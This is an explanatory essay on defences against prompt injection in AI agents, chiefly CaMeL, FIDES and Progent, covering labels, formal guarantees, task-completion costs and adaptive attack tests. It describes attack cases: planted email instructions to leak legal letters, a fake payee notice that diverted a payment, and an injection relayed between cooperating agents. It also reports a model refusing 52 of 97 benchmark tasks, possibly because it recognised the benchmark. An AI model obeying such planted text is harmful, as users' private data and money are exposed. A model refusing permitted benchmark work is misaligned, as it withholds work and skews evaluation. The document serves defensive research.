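The best-known design is CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, which divides the assistant's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the contents of an email or web page, and writes a short Python program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

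For the user in the contract dispute, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = search_mailbox("contract dispute")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails, including the one with the planted instruction, where the planning model can't see them. The second line passes them to the quarantined model. Suppose the planted instruction completely fools this model, and it returns a request to send the lawyer's letters to the other side. The interpreter treats the output as text and stores it as the summary. The third line shows that text to the user. No line of the program sends email, so no email goes out.

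Like a parameterised query, the program fixes the structure of the task before the untrusted text arrives.

### Labels on the data

If the user also wants the assistant to answer the other side's question about meeting dates, the program needs a line that emails the other side, and the quarantined model has to draft the text. The planted instruction still can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can make the draft quote the lawyer's letters.

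CaMeL's labels are meant to stop this. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the general rule for combining such labels. Anything derived from two sources may go only to people who are allowed to read both. If the quarantined model read the letters and the other side's emails before writing the draft, the permitted readers are

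$$\{\text{user, lawyer}\}\cap\{\text{user, lawyer, other side}\}=\{\text{user, lawyer}\}$$

The other side isn't among them, so the software blocks the reply. It would also block an innocent draft, because the label depends only on what the model read. To send a reply, the program would have to show the quarantined model only the other side's emails, and the model would then have no letters to quote.

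Security engineers call this information-flow control. Costa and colleagues built their own version, FIDES, which also labels data as trusted or untrusted. Its policy can require that an email's recipient come from trusted text while allowing untrusted text in the body. The planning model can also get a yes-or-no answer about a hidden email, so an attacker controls only one bit of what the planner sees. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks worked with the policy checks off, so hiding the text from the planner was not enough by itself.

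*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes simpler options for an email assistant, such as asking the user to confirm each action or fixing a list of actions in advance. It also warns that an injection can still tamper with a reply that a quarantined model drafts, for instance by adding another injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

### What the guarantee covers

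CaMeL's main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that untrusted text can't add any action that the program didn't already contain. This holds even if the quarantined model follows every planted instruction it reads, so the guarantee doesn't depend on training.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove related results about leaks. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same limits but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary one wouldn't also reveal. A small dual-model system with labels like CaMeL's passes this test even when the attacker chooses every answer the quarantined model gives, as long as the attacker can't see which requests the software refused. However,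 that system also refuses to send the honest reply, which makes it much less useful.

The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the summary. A planted instruction can still make the quarantined model give the wrong court date or leave out a settlement offer. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm.

An attacker may also put a wrong value in a field that the plan leaves open. In an example from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attack added an ordinary-looking notice that the payee's account had changed. The notice contained nothing that read like a command, so it passed an injection filter, and the agent paid the attacker. Limiting the plan to a single payment wouldn't prevent this. A policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources would, but it would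 also stop the user from paying a genuine new supplier whose details appear only on the bill. Labels also can't show whether an approval quoted in an email is real.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the next step depends on what the assistant reads. A program can handle these with a branch, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can then decide which branch runs, but not what the branches contain. If the program sends the other side "yes" or "no" depending on the quarantined model's answer, an attacker who controls that answer can still leak information by making it depend on something in the letters. Dongol proved that a labelled system can leak when its plan branches in this way.

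The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. The team fixed this by making agents pass data through a separate channel, which is another boundary that ordinary code can enforce.

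All of this relies on correct labels. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the chat box, the software will treat it as the user's own.

### The cost in completed tasks

In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Later measurements by other teams vary much more. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, leaving out the three weakest models.

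| Model | Measured by | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Ma and colleagues | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Ma and colleagues | 77.2% | 52.6% |
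| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ma and colleagues | 70.2% | 40.4% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and set no policies on the data, so their figures don't include any loss of performance that policies would cause. The figures for Fable 5 also exclude the 52 of 97 tasks it refused, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. Ma and colleagues used the developers' own policies on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

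Most failures in the multi-agent tests happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only do what its program already provides for. Stronger models should be better at planning for the unexpected, and Peters-Gill and colleagues find that the performance loss tends to shrink as models improve, though not reliably. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21.

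More open-ended work may be harder still. AgentDyn's tasks require following a third party's instructions. According to Ma and colleagues, the AgentDyn paper reports that CaMeL completed none of them with any model evaluated. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks.

### Tests with adaptive attackers

Most published figures for these defences come from static attacks. Many trained defences also looked strong against static attacks until Nasr and colleagues broke them with adaptive ones. Narisetty and colleagues set out to run an adaptive test, but they attacked only Progent and compared CaMeL, FIDES and others without testing them.

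Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task goes on. The researchers aimed at that model, with injections that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. The agent and the rule-writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three kinds of task, the results were:

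| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, static attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The result is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against stronger attackers, because the adaptive attack was less successful than the static one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the command made the agent less likely to carry it out. They used one handwritten template, and they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this type of defence.

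In the broader AutoDojo test, Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback, and tried this against ten defences. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0% against one filter and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts an agent's actions but uses a language model to judge some of them. Against CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and at most 1.8% succeeded on any of the five models tested.

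This fits the theory that outside limits are strongest where enforcing them doesn't depend on a language model. But the attacker had only six rounds, compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed, and didn't know which defence it faced. A well-funded attacker who knew CaMeL's policies would probably look for the gaps described above. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information through side effects, such as whether the program stops with an error.

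### What is left for training to do

Outside limits change how much an attack success rate matters. If *n* malicious emails reach an assistant, each works with probability *p*, and each success costs *L*, the expected loss is

$$n\,p\,L$$

Training lowers *p*, the chance that an attack works, while outside limits mainly lower *L*, the harm each successful attack does. Suppose 1,000 malicious emails arrive and 0.5% of them work, as in the public competition against Claude Opus 4.5. An assistant that summarises public newsletters would produce five misleading summaries. If each did $1 of harm, the total would be $5, and few operators would mind. An assistant that leaked a user's legal letters might do $100,000 of harm each time, or $500,000 in total. Training alone would have to reduce *p* to one in 20 million to bring that total down to $5. Testers would need about 60 million attempts, all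 unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that *p* was that low, and the result would apply only to attackers like the ones in the test.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot but dangerous to an agent that can write to a database. The worst combination is Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to secrets, reads untrusted text and can send messages. Removing any one of these makes a low but non-zero attack success rate much easier to accept.

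In Dongol's simplest example, an agent looks up the user's account number and then reads a stranger's email, which tells it to fetch a web address containing the number. If the software permanently withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the number can't leak this way. Dongol proved this for every plan, under assumptions that include each injection triggering only one tool call. Withdrawing the tool any later leaves a gap that an attacker can use. With the same limit on sending, the legal assistant could obey 5% of planted instructions and still email nothing to the other side.

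That limit also prevents the assistant from sending a reply the user wants. The user could approve each reply. If they approve only use of the sending tool, a planted instruction can make the assistant use that approval to send private data instead. If they approve the exact message, the software will send only that message. This protects the user only if they read the message, and people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

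With such limits in place, training only has to teach a model that reads and summarises to treat a planted instruction as part of the text, which is roughly the aim of SecAlign and its successors. If the model fails, the user gets a bad summary instead of a leak. A bad summary may still be serious if the user relies on it to meet a court deadline.

Training matters most when the user lets a text decide what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 32.3% of the time when the request was complete, and 79.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, although only four tasks were of the second kind. The defences Progent and DRIFT kept both rates below 9%, partly because their rules often allowed the agent only to read during these open-ended tasks. An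 operator who wants the agent to work through a to-do list has to loosen those rules, and the user then depends again on the model's ability to tell genuine items from planted ones.
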